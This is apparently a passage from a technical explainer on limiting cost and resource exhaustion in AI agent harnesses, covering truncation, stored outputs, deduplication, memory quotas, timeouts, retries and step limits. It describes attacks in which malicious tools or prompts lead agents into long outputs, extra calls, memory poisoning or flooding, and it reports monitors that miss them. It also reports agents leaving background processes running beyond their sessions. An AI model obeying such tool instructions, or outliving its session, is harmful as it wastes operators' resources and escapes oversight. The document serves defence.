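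Cutting tool outputs heavily may remove information that agents need. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents later used only 27% of the tokens in tool outputs and never used 36% of the outputs. But the analysis counted a line as used only if the agent later referred to a value in it, so a restriction that the agent obeyed without referring to it would count as unused.

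Telling the model that a result was truncated appears to help. In *TurnCost*, fewer than 1% of returns carried a truncation notice, but 367 of the 600 runs had at least one. When the notice suggested how to narrow the request, the agent narrowed it in its next action 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% when the notice made no suggestion. Only 50 of the 518 notices lacked a suggestion, and the two kinds were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may have other causes.

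Paging lets the model fetch the rest of a cut-off result, but no agent did so in the session logs that Petrova and colleagues examined. The agents went on to their next step instead. The logs come from one product, and nobody has confirmed the finding elsewhere. If it holds more widely, paging has the same effect as truncation, and the first page has to contain whatever the agent needs.

A file's position on that page seems to matter much less. Petrova and colleagues gave five models lists of files and asked which file contained the relevant code. Better sorting put the right file first in about 70% of tasks instead of 50%, but each model's accuracy changed by less than three percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models answered only a single question, and the right file was always in the list, so the result doesn't show how they would perform on a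 complete repair.

A malicious tool can also use paging to prolong a session. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the attacker's tool returns partial search results with an instruction to continue on the next page, and the agent follows it. If the host fetches the complete result once, within its byte limit, and serves the pages itself, the tool can't keep adding pages.

Storing the item preserves all of it, and the model gets a preview and a file path or identifier. In *Solving Context Window Overflow in AI Agents* (2025), other tools accept the identifier as input, so the model can pass a large result between tools without reading it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that moving outputs of more than 8,000 characters (about 2,000 tokens) to files and briefly summarising smaller ones extended typical sessions from 15–20 turns to 30–40 before the context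 had to be compressed.

But a model may not open the stored file. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur et al., 2026) tested models on 158 multiple-choice questions, which they answered by running a geochemistry simulator. The host either put the simulator's report into the context or saved it to a file and gave the model a table of contents. To isolate the effect of delivery, the researchers took runs in which GPT-5.2 had already completed a simulation and continued each one both ways. Accuracy was 9.4 percentage points lower with the saved report. In the full runs, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 11.3 points lower with the saved report, while GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no detectable loss.

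The GPT models lost accuracy because, in 42–60% of runs, they left the report unopened and read a second file that they had asked the simulator to write. This file gave the same result with more digits, which the models often cut off instead of rounding. In one run, the report gave the correct answer as 2.751, but GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in its own file and answered 2.750. An instruction to round to the right precision didn't help, but telling GPT-5.2 to answer from the report restored its accuracy, as did putting reports of up to 100,000 characters directly into the context.

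For most tool returns, a sensible default is to include anything below the cap in full, store anything above it in a file, and tell the model which file is authoritative. However, reading stored files takes further calls, the files use storage, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* notes that they can contain secrets the host has not removed.

### Valid returns that are still expensive

Tool outputs that fit their schema can still run up a large bill, as in the 100-call session in the first section. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends checking outputs against their schema, but Zhang and colleagues object that "Schema conformity is not an economic bound". A schema can set maximum lengths, but the tool's supplier writes it and may be the attacker, so the host needs its own limits.

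Even these measures don't stop an attack that uses moderate-sized returns. The attack with the most expensive sessions in DoW-Bench used blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens. Many ordinary returns in coding work are at least that long, and a cap of 2,000 tokens would let the blocks through. If every return in the 20-call session reaches that cap, the total rises from 230,000 to 420,000 input tokens, which is tolerable. If the returns also cause the agent to make 100 calls, the total is 10.1 million.

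A limit on the model's total input catches some attacks that a limit on each return misses. When Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded attacks, a fixed limit of 20,000 tokens stopped all six types without interrupting any of 1,050 benign runs, although it acted later than a rule based on how fast the input grew.

### Limits on output length

Input checks also miss requests that take little computation to read but a lot to answer. Most providers let the host set a maximum number of output tokens for each call. With models that reason before they answer, the maximum often includes the reasoning, so if it is set too low, the model can use up all its tokens before it starts to answer. A low maximum can also cut off a tool request partway through. The host must recognise that the output is incomplete and not carry out the partial request.

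The maximum applies to each call separately, so it doesn't limit the total across an agent's many calls. *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker controls an MCP tool server and alters only text that the agent reads, leaving the tool's name and function unchanged. The tool withholds its result until the agent has made several calls, each containing a long passage that the model has to write. It then returns the normal result, and the agent completes the task.

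The team tested six models, including Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Mistral Large, on 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Each query normally needed one tool. Without the attack, average output per query ranged from 87 to 1,298 tokens, depending on the model and collection. With the attack, it ranged from 57,255 to 90,298. The increases ranged from 66-fold to 658-fold. The largest was for Mistral Large, which averaged 87 tokens without the attack.

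Between 76% and 96% of the attacked queries both used the excess tokens and ended with a correct answer. In normal operation, the models answered 84% to 100% of queries correctly. The attack cut the throughput of ordinary work on the same server by about half, so other users would have noticed it sooner than the person who asked the question.

Each call in these tests could produce at most 16,384 output tokens. An older attack that inflates a single reply stayed below that limit, averaging about 13,000 tokens at most. Six calls could produce up to 98,304 tokens.

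The existing monitors did poorly. One filtered text by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The attack scored between 11 and 15, far below the alarm thresholds of 39 to 94 derived from benign tool descriptions. A second monitor prompted the model to judge whether it should stop its own behaviour. Two further models, trained to recognise unsafe content, checked the record of the whole run. Each monitor flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The low rates are understandable, since nothing in the text was unsafe and the long passages looked like a required part of the procedure.

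Limits on tokens and tool calls per session capped the resources the attack could use but didn't stop it. For most models, the attack used as much of the allowance as it could and still completed the task. All the experiments ran in a simulator with placeholder tool results, on models that are now well behind the best available, so success rates on current commercial agents could be quite different.

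The results suggest setting a much lower output limit for tool requests than for final answers, a control that Zhou and colleagues did not test. A weather lookup, for example, needs only a place and a date. If the host allowed 2,000 output tokens for each step that requests a tool, six steps could produce at most 12,000 tokens, about an eighth of what the setting in the experiment allowed. An agent that writes program files through a tool would need a higher limit for that tool. The host usually has to give the provider the limit before the model has chosen a tool, so it may have to set the limit by the stage of the task.

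A short prompt can cause long outputs without a malicious tool. In *ThinkTrap*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find 20-token prompts that make a model write or reason at extreme length. Such prompts would pass every size check in this section. The search needs only the length of each reply, and it worked on commercial models at a cost of about 2 to 44 cents in the examples given.

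Li and colleagues then sent ten of these prompts a minute to a small model on a server with four older consumer graphics cards, and varied the output cap.

| Output cap per request | Most output the attack could demand | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 21 tokens per second | Stable |
| 256 tokens | 43 tokens per second | Marked slowdown |
| 1,024 tokens | 171 tokens per second | Almost as bad as with no cap |

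They conclude that output caps are impractical, because 128 tokens is too few for most users. The middle column, which is simple multiplication, suggests only that this server seems to have been overwhelmed somewhere above 21 tokens per second. Zhou and colleagues' eight-card server handled about 2,900 to 5,100 tokens per second of ordinary work, so a cap of 1,024 tokens would probably have protected it at the same attack rate. The right cap depends on the server's capacity and on how many requests an attacker can send.

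Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a larger server. The first stopped any output that kept repeating the same four-token sequences. The service still collapsed after several tens of attack prompts, because the outputs repeated ideas in varied wording, and inspecting every output reduced throughput from the start.

The second was a scheduler that gave each request a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, before moving it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker but slowed legitimate requests for long answers. According to the paper, several attackers at once could still congest the queue. Only those who run the model themselves can use the scheduler. It shares out computing time but doesn't necessarily reduce the total, so a customer who pays by the token still needs a limit on output.

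## Removing duplicates and limiting what is kept

A cap on the size of each return does not stop an agent from collecting ten moderate returns with the same content. An agent that keeps checking whether a job has finished may receive the same 1,000-token status page each time, and if the host keeps every return, the context fills with copies. Copies also build up in saved memory, but more slowly. If a user mentions in five different sessions that she prefers aisle seats, the agent may save that preference five times.

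The host can remove duplicates and limit how much it keeps and for how long. To choose between these methods, the operator needs a list of what the system stores and who can add to that data.

### An inventory of retained data

| Retained data | Who can add to it | What growth costs | When it can usually go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The user, the model and every tool | Input tokens on each later call | When the session ends |
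| Saved memories | The agent, and anyone whose text it reads | Searches, and tokens in later sessions | When out of date or unused |
| Files and stored tool returns | Users, tools and the agent | Storage, and tokens when the agent reopens them | When the task ends, unless the user wants them |
| Caches | Anyone who sends a new request | Memory or disk space | At any time |
| Logs | Every call, including refused ones | Storage | After a fixed retention period |

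More people can write to an agent's memory than its operator may expect. The attacker in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) is a regular user who adds records through ordinary queries, limited only by rate limits. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes an outsider who knows neither the model nor the contents of the store but gets the agent to save something during a normal task. In *AdMem* (2026), a memory system that turns the results of an agent's actions into guidance for later tasks, any text from the agent's environment can end up in the store.

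All three works are about planting harmful records. Filling a store is easier because the content of the records doesn't matter. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes current memory systems as storing inputs without restriction, and proposes checking each candidate record against a set of rules before admitting it. Simple rules can limit resource use by restricting which sources may cause a write, how many records a task may add, and how long each record may be. An agent that answers billing questions may need to save a customer's preferred language, but probably nothing from the web pages it reads.

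### Exact copies

To find exact copies, the host normalises each new item by removing differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text. With a standard method such as SHA-256, two different texts practically never have the same hash. If the hash matches an earlier one, the host replaces the item with a short reference to the first copy; otherwise it keeps the item. *Entropy Gate* (2026) describes applying this procedure to each paragraph of a prompt, which catches repeats within longer texts.

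In the 20-call session from the first section, the total input was 230,000 tokens. Suppose that returns 2 to 10 are identical to the first. The model reads return 2 on 18 later calls, return 3 on 17, and so on down to return 10, which it reads on 10, so it reads copies 126 times in all. Replacing each 1,000-token copy with a 20-token reference saves 980 tokens per reading, or 123,480 in total, which reduces the session's input to 106,520 tokens.

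*Entropy Gate* estimates the tokens saved in one call as

p · (M − 1) · ℓ

where M is the number of blocks in the prompt, p is the probability that a block repeats an earlier one, and ℓ is the average length of a block. In the last call of the example, M = 19, p = 9/18 and ℓ = 1,000, so the estimate is 9,000 tokens. The formula leaves out the nine references, which take up 180 tokens. It follows that blocks shorter than the reference aren't worth replacing.

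Real copies often differ slightly. If the status page shows the current time, all ten hashes differ and the total stays at 230,000 with exact hashing. The host could strip out times when it normalises the text, but it would then treat two log entries from different days as the same event. Hashing by paragraph is safer. If the time is in a separate 50-token paragraph at the end, the host can replace the other 950 tokens with one reference, and the total falls to 112,820.

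Exact deduplication mainly helps with accidental repetition, because an attacker can defeat it by changing something in every paragraph. One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues built varies the format and length of its returns to get past defences that detect repeated text. Its priced sessions still cost about four-fifths as much on average as those with constant padding, so variation doesn't seem to weaken the attack much.

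Removing duplicates takes little computing time. *Merlin* (Schelpe, 2026) reports a median of 1.1 microseconds to remove the copies from 15 passages, five of them unique. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered benchmark questions with and without the copies. Removing the copies changed average accuracy by 0.0 percentage points in the main test and by −0.5 in a second one, and no individual loss was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Schelpe's company makes the closed-source program used in these tests, but Python's built-in method was about as fast, so an operator doesn't need a special product.

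How much deduplication saves depends almost entirely on the data. Schelpe reports reductions of 0.16% for a clean academic collection, 24% for a constructed set of company documents and 80% for long conversations. The tests of answer quality didn't cover the tool histories of working agents, where repetition can be informative. For example, an agent can tell from ten identical status pages that a job hasn't moved for half an hour. A reference that replaces a repeated result should therefore include the time of the call and a note that the result was unchanged. Two identical lines in a bank statement may be two payments, so the host shouldn't deduplicate records of events unless it also keeps a count.

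### Keeping the cache intact

The cache discount applies only to input that repeats the beginning of an earlier call, so the price depends on which copy the host keeps. Keeping the first copy and replacing later ones as they arrive leaves the existing context unchanged. If the host keeps the newest copy instead, it has to replace older ones in the middle of the context, and the provider charges full price for all the input that follows a replaced copy.

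Shortening an agent's history can cut its input substantially while barely reducing the bill. *TokenPilot* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of shortening the history of an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini, which worked through a series of office, research and programming tasks without its history being cleared in between. One method, Pichay, moves old content out of the context. It cut total input by 40%, from 31.0 million tokens to 18.6 million, but the bill fell only from $7.24 to $7.20. Cheap cached input fell by 13.3 million tokens, while full-price input rose by 0.9 million and the agent wrote more output.

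In a separate test, with the history cleared after each task, the team began by replacing changing details near the start of the prompt, such as directory paths and timestamps, with fixed placeholders. This cut the cost from $8.31 to $4.35 without removing any content or lowering the score. An operator who judges deduplication by the number of tokens removed can therefore overestimate the saving and overlook a simpler fix.

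### Near-duplicates

Two records can mean nearly the same thing but have different hashes, such as "prefers aisle seats" and "always asks for a seat on the aisle". To detect these pairs, the host uses a model to convert each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The host usually compares embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the host treats the records as duplicates and drops one or merges them.

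Different systems use different thresholds. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a memory store that uses 0.92 to filter new records and 0.95 for a later clean-up that suppresses the less important record of each pair. In tests of rule-based clean-up, *MemRefine* (2026) found that 0.8 worked best when the store had to shrink to between 70% and 40% of its original size, while 0.9 was slightly better at 30%. Scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, so an operator can't simply copy these values.

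*Selective Forgetting* (2026) describes a way to choose the merge threshold. The developers wrote a series of prompts that referred to the same things in different words, checked which references the system merged at different thresholds, and chose the threshold with the best balance between correct and wrong merges. For a memory store, such a test set should include pairs that look alike but must stay separate, such as "the client approved the March invoice" and "the client has not approved the March invoice".

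A similarity threshold alone can't rule out mistaking different examples for duplicates. *AIBL* (2026), a system that learns from stored examples of past decisions, also compares outcomes. If a new example closely resembles an old one but its outcome is too far from those recorded for the old one, the system stores it separately, because the embedding may have missed the detail that made the outcomes differ.

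Merging records seems to preserve accuracy much better than deleting them. *MemFolder* (2026) halved the number of records in a memory store and tested the agent on two sets of questions about long conversations. Average accuracy was 57.7% with all the records, 57.2% after merging and 51.1% after deletion. Keeping 30% of the records made searches between 1.9 and 5.3 times faster on average.

The host can check a merge before accepting it. *MEMOIR* (2026) requires three things:

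- enough "lossless" verdicts when a model judges the merged record in response to three differently worded prompts;
- sufficient coverage of the original content when the system searches for it;
- a length of no more than 90% of the originals combined.

The verdicts take model calls, so an attacker who can add many similar records can also make the clean-up expensive. The clean-up needs a token budget like any other task.

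### When to clean up

A host can keep duplicates out of the store by checking each record before writing it. In *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several users and agents, a model compares each candidate record with existing ones, then creates a new record, updates an old one or does nothing. However, this check delays every write and can require more computation as the store grows.

Agno, which makes a framework for building agents, warns in its documentation that in one of its memory modes, each change to memory triggers an additional model call that loads all of the user's existing memories. With 200 memories, a single update can use more than 10,000 tokens, or roughly 50 per memory. If a store grows from nothing to 200 memories one at a time, loading the earlier ones takes 50 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 995,000 tokens. The total grows in the same way as in a conversation that keeps every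 tool return, but over weeks of sessions. If the store held at most 50 memories, the same 200 additions would take about 436,000 tokens.

Periodic clean-up avoids the delay. *MemCode* (2026) groups similar records outside normal operation and then has a model merge or update them. But the store can grow without limit between clean-ups, so it still needs a hard quota. Comparing every pair of records also takes much more computation as the store grows. A store of 10,000 records contains about 50 million pairs, so larger systems use a search index or compare records only within a group.

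A reasonable combination is to check hashes at every write, use the embedding filter only for saved memories, and run merges that require a model in a scheduled job with its own budget.

### Merging facts that differ

Similar records can contradict each other for several reasons, and each calls for different treatment. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists three. A fact may have changed, as when a user moves from Leeds to York. A stored fact may have been wrong from the start, and the user corrects it. Or both statements may be true in different situations, as when a user wants short answers at work and detailed ones when studying. Always keeping the newest record handles the move correctly but would lose one of the two preferences. It would also let an attacker replace a true record by getting the agent to save a false one later.

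As a precaution, *MemCode* does not merge groups in which the number of records matters, restricts merging where facts change over time, and avoids mixing statements from different speakers. After a merge, it archives the old records with a pointer to the new one, which makes errors easier to trace. Merging therefore saves tokens and search time but doesn't free disk space, because the archive still takes up storage.

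The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that merging can also lose exceptions. A summary of forty routine refunds and one disputed refund may leave out the disputed one. Repeated rewriting seems particularly risky. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved a set of visual puzzles without any memory, then turned the correct solutions into general notes. With those notes, it failed 46% of the puzzles it had solved. In a related test, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round when the model updated its notes after each puzzle, but stayed at its maximum when the model wrote its notes from all the solutions at once.

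These notes were general lessons, and merging two records about seat preferences is simpler. Still, the result is a reason to keep the original records for a while and merge from them each time, instead of merging records that have already been merged.

### What removing history saves and costs

No published study appears to test deduplication by itself as a defence against resource exhaustion in agents. The closest is an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on three policies for keeping tool returns. The first kept every return in full. The second kept the newest return and replaced earlier ones with short markers showing their source. The third replaced returns with lists of facts that the host extracted by fixed rules, without calling a model.

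The team used two classes of 12 tasks each. In the first class, every return repeated all the task facts so far and added opaque extra data. In the second, each return contained a different record that the agent needed later. The team planned 144 sessions to run each task under all three policies at two providers, Groq and Mistral, and 143 of them yielded complete cost data.

| | Groq | Mistral |
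|---|---|---|
| Repeated facts: extra cost of keeping everything, compared with deletion | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| Repeated facts: extra cost of keeping everything, compared with compression | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| Different facts: tasks completed with compression | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Different facts: tasks completed with deletion | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

In the first class, older returns were redundant by design, so removing them did roughly what ideal deduplication would do. Exact hashing of whole returns would have found no duplicates, because each return contained something new. The cost figures suggest that a method that recognised all the redundancy could save only about a hundredth of a cent per short, ordinary session. Longer sessions and larger returns would increase the savings, because the model would reread more redundant text.

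In the second class, results only look redundant, and most tasks failed when the host deleted them. Deletion cost less than compression only at Mistral. A near-duplicate filter could cause the same failures if its similarity threshold is too low, but exact deduplication shouldn't, because it always keeps one full copy.

Compression was easier in this experiment because the host could find the facts in fixed fields, which web pages and error logs lack. A language model can shorten free text. In an example from *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025), a model replaced a long list of mostly successful software tests with a brief placeholder and kept the failing test, which reduced the step from 1,995 tokens to 259. But each reduction takes another model call, and the model chooses what to remove after reading text that an attacker may have written.

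Chen and colleagues apply fixed rules when a subtask ends. The host replaces the subtask's dialogue with a summary of limited length, assembled from structured fields. The full transcript goes into an audit log that the model doesn't read again. If the necessary information doesn't fit in the summary, the host must not continue normally, so that it never silently drops a permission or an unfinished obligation.

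In long sessions the savings can be far larger than in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also ran an agent through a series of tasks, carrying its history from one to the next, at a cost of $81.52. Keeping only the most recent messages reduced this to $13.70, and the score fell from 63.4 to 60.7. Many operators would accept that loss, but a small drop in the average score can include a few tasks that failed because they needed older messages.

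### Expiry dates and storage quotas

Records that aren't duplicates can still pile up, so each can be given an expiry date and deleted after a set time. If a store gains w records a day and keeps each for d days, it levels off at w × d records. For example, 20 new records a day with a 30-day expiry make 600. An attacker who adds 2,000 a day could raise that to about 60,000, so the store also needs a quota.

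The host can delete records a set time after their creation, but this can remove a fact that the agent uses every day. It can instead count from each record's last use, but then a looping agent or an attacker can stop useless records from expiring by reading them. An operator can renew records on use but set a maximum age, after which the user or a clean-up job has to confirm them. Some facts also have natural expiry dates, such as a flight number, which the agent doesn't need long after the flight.

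A storage quota for each user limits total storage. If each of 10,000 users may store 100 megabytes, their data will take up at most one terabyte. The quota should also limit the number of records, since many small records use little disk space but slow down searches and clean-ups. Files that the agent creates for a user should count towards that user's quota, or the agent could fill the disk while every user appears to be within the limit.

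AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP04 Track agent memory utilization metrics* recommends summarising the current context, pruning session data or merging long-term records, depending on which kind of memory is running short. This is a vendor's advice, given without test results. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how well expiry dates or per-user storage quotas protect agents, or how often they remove data that a legitimate user needed.

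### Choosing what to evict

When a store is full, the host must refuse new records or evict old ones. *AIBL* evicts in two stages. Each record has an activation score, which measures how readily the system recalls it. When the score falls below a threshold, the system moves the record to a separate store of forgotten records. Each store has its own capacity, and when the forgotten store is full, the system removes the oldest records first. This leaves time to recover a record that the system set aside too early.

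Xu and colleagues compared rules for deciding which finished tasks to keep in the context. In sessions of similar tasks, keeping any task that was active in the last three turns scored 79.0 and cost $5.86. Using a model to estimate whether each task would still be useful scored 78.8 and cost $4.69. Keeping tasks whose files the agent had recently read scored only 74.1. In sessions that mixed different kinds of task, the three-turn rule scored 69.8 and the model scored 69.2, and the model was again cheaper. Recency is therefore a decent default for an operator who doesn't want a model to make the decision.

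Evicting task history too early can use more tokens than it saves. In one session the team traced, four tasks in a row used the same transcript. When the host removed each task's history immediately, the agent had to reread the transcript from the beginning for each task. Evicting every turn also invalidated the cache. Checking every three turns gave the best balance in their tests.

Shortening tool returns works better when the agent can retrieve the originals. The same system stores the full version of each shortened return under its hash and gives the agent a tool to retrieve it. Without that tool, the score fell from 80.9 to 77.1 and the cost rose from $2.87 to $4.03, because the agent made more calls to find the missing content. The agents in the logs of Petrova and colleagues never fetched a second page, so the way the host presents the option probably matters. References that replace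 duplicates also depend on a stored original, so if the host evicts the first copy of a return, it must move the full text to one of the references or keep it retrievable.

An attacker can use eviction to delete useful records. Suppose a user's store holds 1,000 records and the host removes the oldest first when it is full. A malicious tool that gets the agent to save 50 records per session can replace everything in 20 sessions without exceeding the quota. Refusing new records when the store is full would protect the old ones, but the attacker could then fill the store to stop the agent from remembering anything new.

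Giving each source its own quota limits both problems. If records derived from tools have their own allowance of 100, they can displace only one another. The host can also exempt a small number of user-confirmed records from removal. Deduplication helps only if the attacker's records resemble each other.

No study seems to have tested this kind of flooding. *ER-MIA* (2026) comes closest, with an attacker who can only cause extra records to be stored. Those records made two memory systems, Mem0 and A-mem, worse at answering questions, even though the correct records were still there. Mem0 was affected more, and its performance fell further when it retrieved more records per question. The attacker wrote the records to interfere with particular memories, so random clutter might do less harm. Still, the finding suggests that a larger store or a longer list of search results does not protect against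 crowding.

### Copies shared between users

Many users may store the same manual or web page, so keeping one copy for everybody would save the most space. Cloud storage services have used this method for years, but researchers found that it can reveal what other people have stored. *Bandwidth-efficient Storage Services for Mitigating Side Channel Attack* (2017) gives an example in which Alice knows everything in Bob's payroll document except his salary. She uploads versions with different salaries and watches the network traffic. When the service skips an upload because it already has the file, she has found the right figure. The attack works because a salary has relatively few plausible values.

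*CDStore* (2015) deduplicates in two stages so that outsiders cannot observe when copies are removed across users. The user's program looks for copies only among that user's files and uploads everything else. The server then removes copies across users. The service gives up some bandwidth savings but still saves the disk space.

An agent's memory could leak in similar ways. A user may learn about another's records from a faster reply or a message that a fact is "already saved". *AIM* therefore compares private memories only with the same user's private memories, and public memories only with other public ones. Storage quotas can also reveal what others have stored. If a user uploads a 5-megabyte file and their remaining allowance doesn't change, somebody else must have stored it already. The host should count the full size against each user's quota, even when it keeps a single copy.

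Separation by user works only if the host identifies users correctly. If a developer forgets to pass a user identifier, Agno's framework stores everyone's memories under "default", and a deduplicator would then merge them as if they belonged to one person. Elastic, a search software company, warns that without access controls, a search of a shared embedding database on behalf of one user can return another user's memories. The host should reject any write that has no user identifier, and limit both searches and deduplication to one user's memories.

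## Timeouts, step limits and retries

The host also needs limits on time, attempts and steps, because an agent can stay within every size limit, keep no duplicates, and still never finish. If a tool doesn't respond, the session may wait for hours, and a token quota won't end it because waiting uses no tokens. If the tool returns an error every time, the agent may keep retrying until it has used up the whole quota.

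### Choosing timeouts and deadlines

A timeout is the longest the host will wait for one call, and a deadline is the time by which the whole task must end. If each call may take 60 seconds, a 20-call session can last 20 minutes without any call timing out. With a five-minute deadline, the host gives each call 60 seconds or the time remaining, whichever is shorter, so a call that starts after four and a half minutes gets 30 seconds.

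The operator can measure how long calls normally take from the same benign runs it recorded for the quotas. Each tool needs its own timeout, since a file search may take less than a second and a set of software tests several minutes. The timeout should exceed nearly all of the tool's normal durations, because a task makes many calls and any of them could time out. If 1% of normal calls exceed their timeout, independently of one another, 18% of 20-call tasks will have at least one timeout. If 0.1% do, the share falls to 2%.

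How long a model call takes depends mainly on how much the model writes. At 50 tokens per second, a 4,000-token answer takes 80 seconds. A 60-second timeout would cut it off after 3,000 tokens, which the provider may still charge for. Many providers can send the output in pieces as the model writes it. The host can then set a short limit on the gap between pieces to catch a stalled connection, and rely on the output cap to limit the answer's length.

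Deadlines vary just as widely. In 30 short sessions, most of them four-step tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured a median duration of 4.2 seconds, and 95% finished within 6.2 seconds. A coding agent needs minutes. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent Qwen-Code seven programming problems, first with 44 ordinary tools and then with 14 malicious ones added. The malicious tools directed the agent to repeat work, return to earlier stages or take on side tasks. The 142-fold increase mentioned in the first section comes from this study.

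| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Seconds, normal | Seconds, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 (10.9×) | 176 | 449 (2.6×) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million (142.4×) | 82 | 2,260 (27.5×) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million (22.4×) | 77 | 727 (9.5×) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million (5.5×) | 222 | 1,580 (7.1×) |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million (101.3×) | 89 | 925 (10.4×) |

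For four of the five models, token use grew much more than running time, so a deadline is a weak limit on token use. If the operator had given GLM-4.6 three minutes, about twice its normal time, it would have used 6.6 million tokens at its average rate under attack, or 20 times the normal amount. The true figure would probably be lower, because calls get larger as the context grows, but a token limit would have stopped the run much sooner. Deadlines are mainly useful against stalled tools and sessions that tie up a server.

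### Timeouts that leave the work running

When a call times out, the host stops waiting, but the remote service may keep working. Suppose a tool needs 80 seconds to produce a report, and the host tries three times with a 30-second timeout. The service starts a job at 0, 30 and 60 seconds, and the host stops trying at 90. The first report is ready at 80 seconds, but the host stopped waiting for it at 30. The service does 240 seconds of work and the agent gets no report. With no timeout, the service would have done 80 seconds of work and delivered the report.

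Cancelling each job at its timeout reduces the work to 90 seconds. However, the host can only request cancellation, and the service has to act on it. Closing the connection to a model provider may or may not stop the model from generating text. An operator can find out by cancelling a long request and then checking the usage record.

The host can directly end a program on its own machine, along with any other programs that program has started. This matters because agents leave programs running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents with access to email, chat and files, found that the agents readily started background processes with no end condition in response to harmless requests. These processes outlive the session, so a deadline doesn't stop them unless the host keeps a list of everything the agent has started.

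For work that normally takes minutes, a tool can return a job number immediately. The host then checks the job at intervals and calls the model only when something has changed. This also keeps repeated status pages out of the context, so the host doesn't need to deduplicate them.

### How retries multiply

Retries usually follow a timeout, and often several parts of the system retry independently. Suppose the library that sends requests, the tool that uses the library and the host that calls the tool each try three times before reporting a failure. If the service is down, one tool request from the agent causes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, even though each setting looks modest to the person who chose it. With r tries in each of L layers, the total is r^L.

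If each call times out after 30 seconds, the 27 calls take 13.5 minutes. The host then adds an error message to the context, and the model may well request the same tool again, which starts another 27 calls. The retries also add traffic to a service that is already failing, and many agents retrying at once can keep it from recovering.

The simplest remedy is to let one layer retry and limit all the others to a single attempt. If several layers need to retry, they can share one allowance. For example, the host might allow five retries for the whole task and require each layer to draw on that allowance before repeating a call. The task could then make at most five calls beyond those the agent requested. A library that retries without checking the allowance would bypass it, so the operator has to turn off that library's retries.

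Only temporary faults, such as a timeout or a busy service, justify a retry. A request with an invalid argument or a missing permission will fail the same way next time.

Increasing the delay between retries gives a fault time to clear. With waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, five retries are spread over 31 seconds. Adding a random amount to each wait prevents a thousand agents that failed together from all retrying at the same time. But delays slow retries without limiting their number. If waits are capped at one minute and attempts are unlimited, an agent can still retry about 3,700 times between 6 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday.

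A request identifier stops a service from doing the same work twice. The host creates the identifier before the first attempt and sends it with every retry. The service records each identifier with the result. When it receives a repeated identifier, it returns the stored result or waits for the job in progress. In the report example, the second and third attempts would join the first job, and the third would receive the report at 80 seconds. The service would do 80 seconds of work instead of 240.

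The identifier must be unique to the intended action and stay the same across every attempt at it. Two payments of the same amount to the same supplier may both be correct, so they need different identifiers. If a lower layer creates a new identifier for each attempt, the service can't recognise retries as duplicates. A repeated request from the model is harder to classify as a retry or a new action. One cautious rule is to reuse the old identifier if the tool and arguments match and the outcome of the earlier attempt is still unknown. The service also has to keep identifiers for longer than retries can continue, and not every service supports them.

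### The $1.6 million weekend

Articles about runaway agents often repeat a story in which retries cost a company $1.6 million in one weekend. The story appears to come from *The $1.6 Million Weekend*, an article in the software trade publication SD Times. An unnamed enterprise runs an AI service that reviews contracts for $1.58 each. On Friday evening an agent hits a timeout and starts retrying, and by Monday morning the service has processed the same contract a thousand times. The article then multiplies the cost of those reviews by a batch of a thousand contracts to reach $1.6 million.

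The article gives no company name, witness, date or invoice. The total is simply $1.58 × 1,000 × 1,000. Zuplo's *API Cost Protection*, a page from a company that sells usage limits, retells the story as an incident from early 2026, but cites only SD Times. The page's opening attributes the whole sum to one agent that retried a $1.58 call "over a thousand times", but that many calls would cost about $1,600.

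The figures also fit the explanation poorly. SD Times warns of slow retry loops that stay below every rate limit, but a million reviews in the 62 hours between Friday evening and Monday morning would be about 4.5 per second, each involving several model calls. The incident is undocumented, and the article reads more like a worked example than a report. Retry loops are well documented, but the largest loss in Khan's catalogue was about $2,150, close to the cost of a single contract in the story.

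### Limits on steps

A step limit caps the number of times the host calls the model in one task. In the first section's example, stopping after 20 calls instead of 40 cuts the total input by almost three-quarters. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the DoW-Bench attacks, with a correlation of 0.79 between the average number of turns and the growth in input across 24 combinations of model family and attack.

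The hard part is choosing the number. The team tried three settings:

| Setting | Tool turns in a row | Calls per turn | Calls in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Moderate | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Relaxed | 10 | 5 | 30 |

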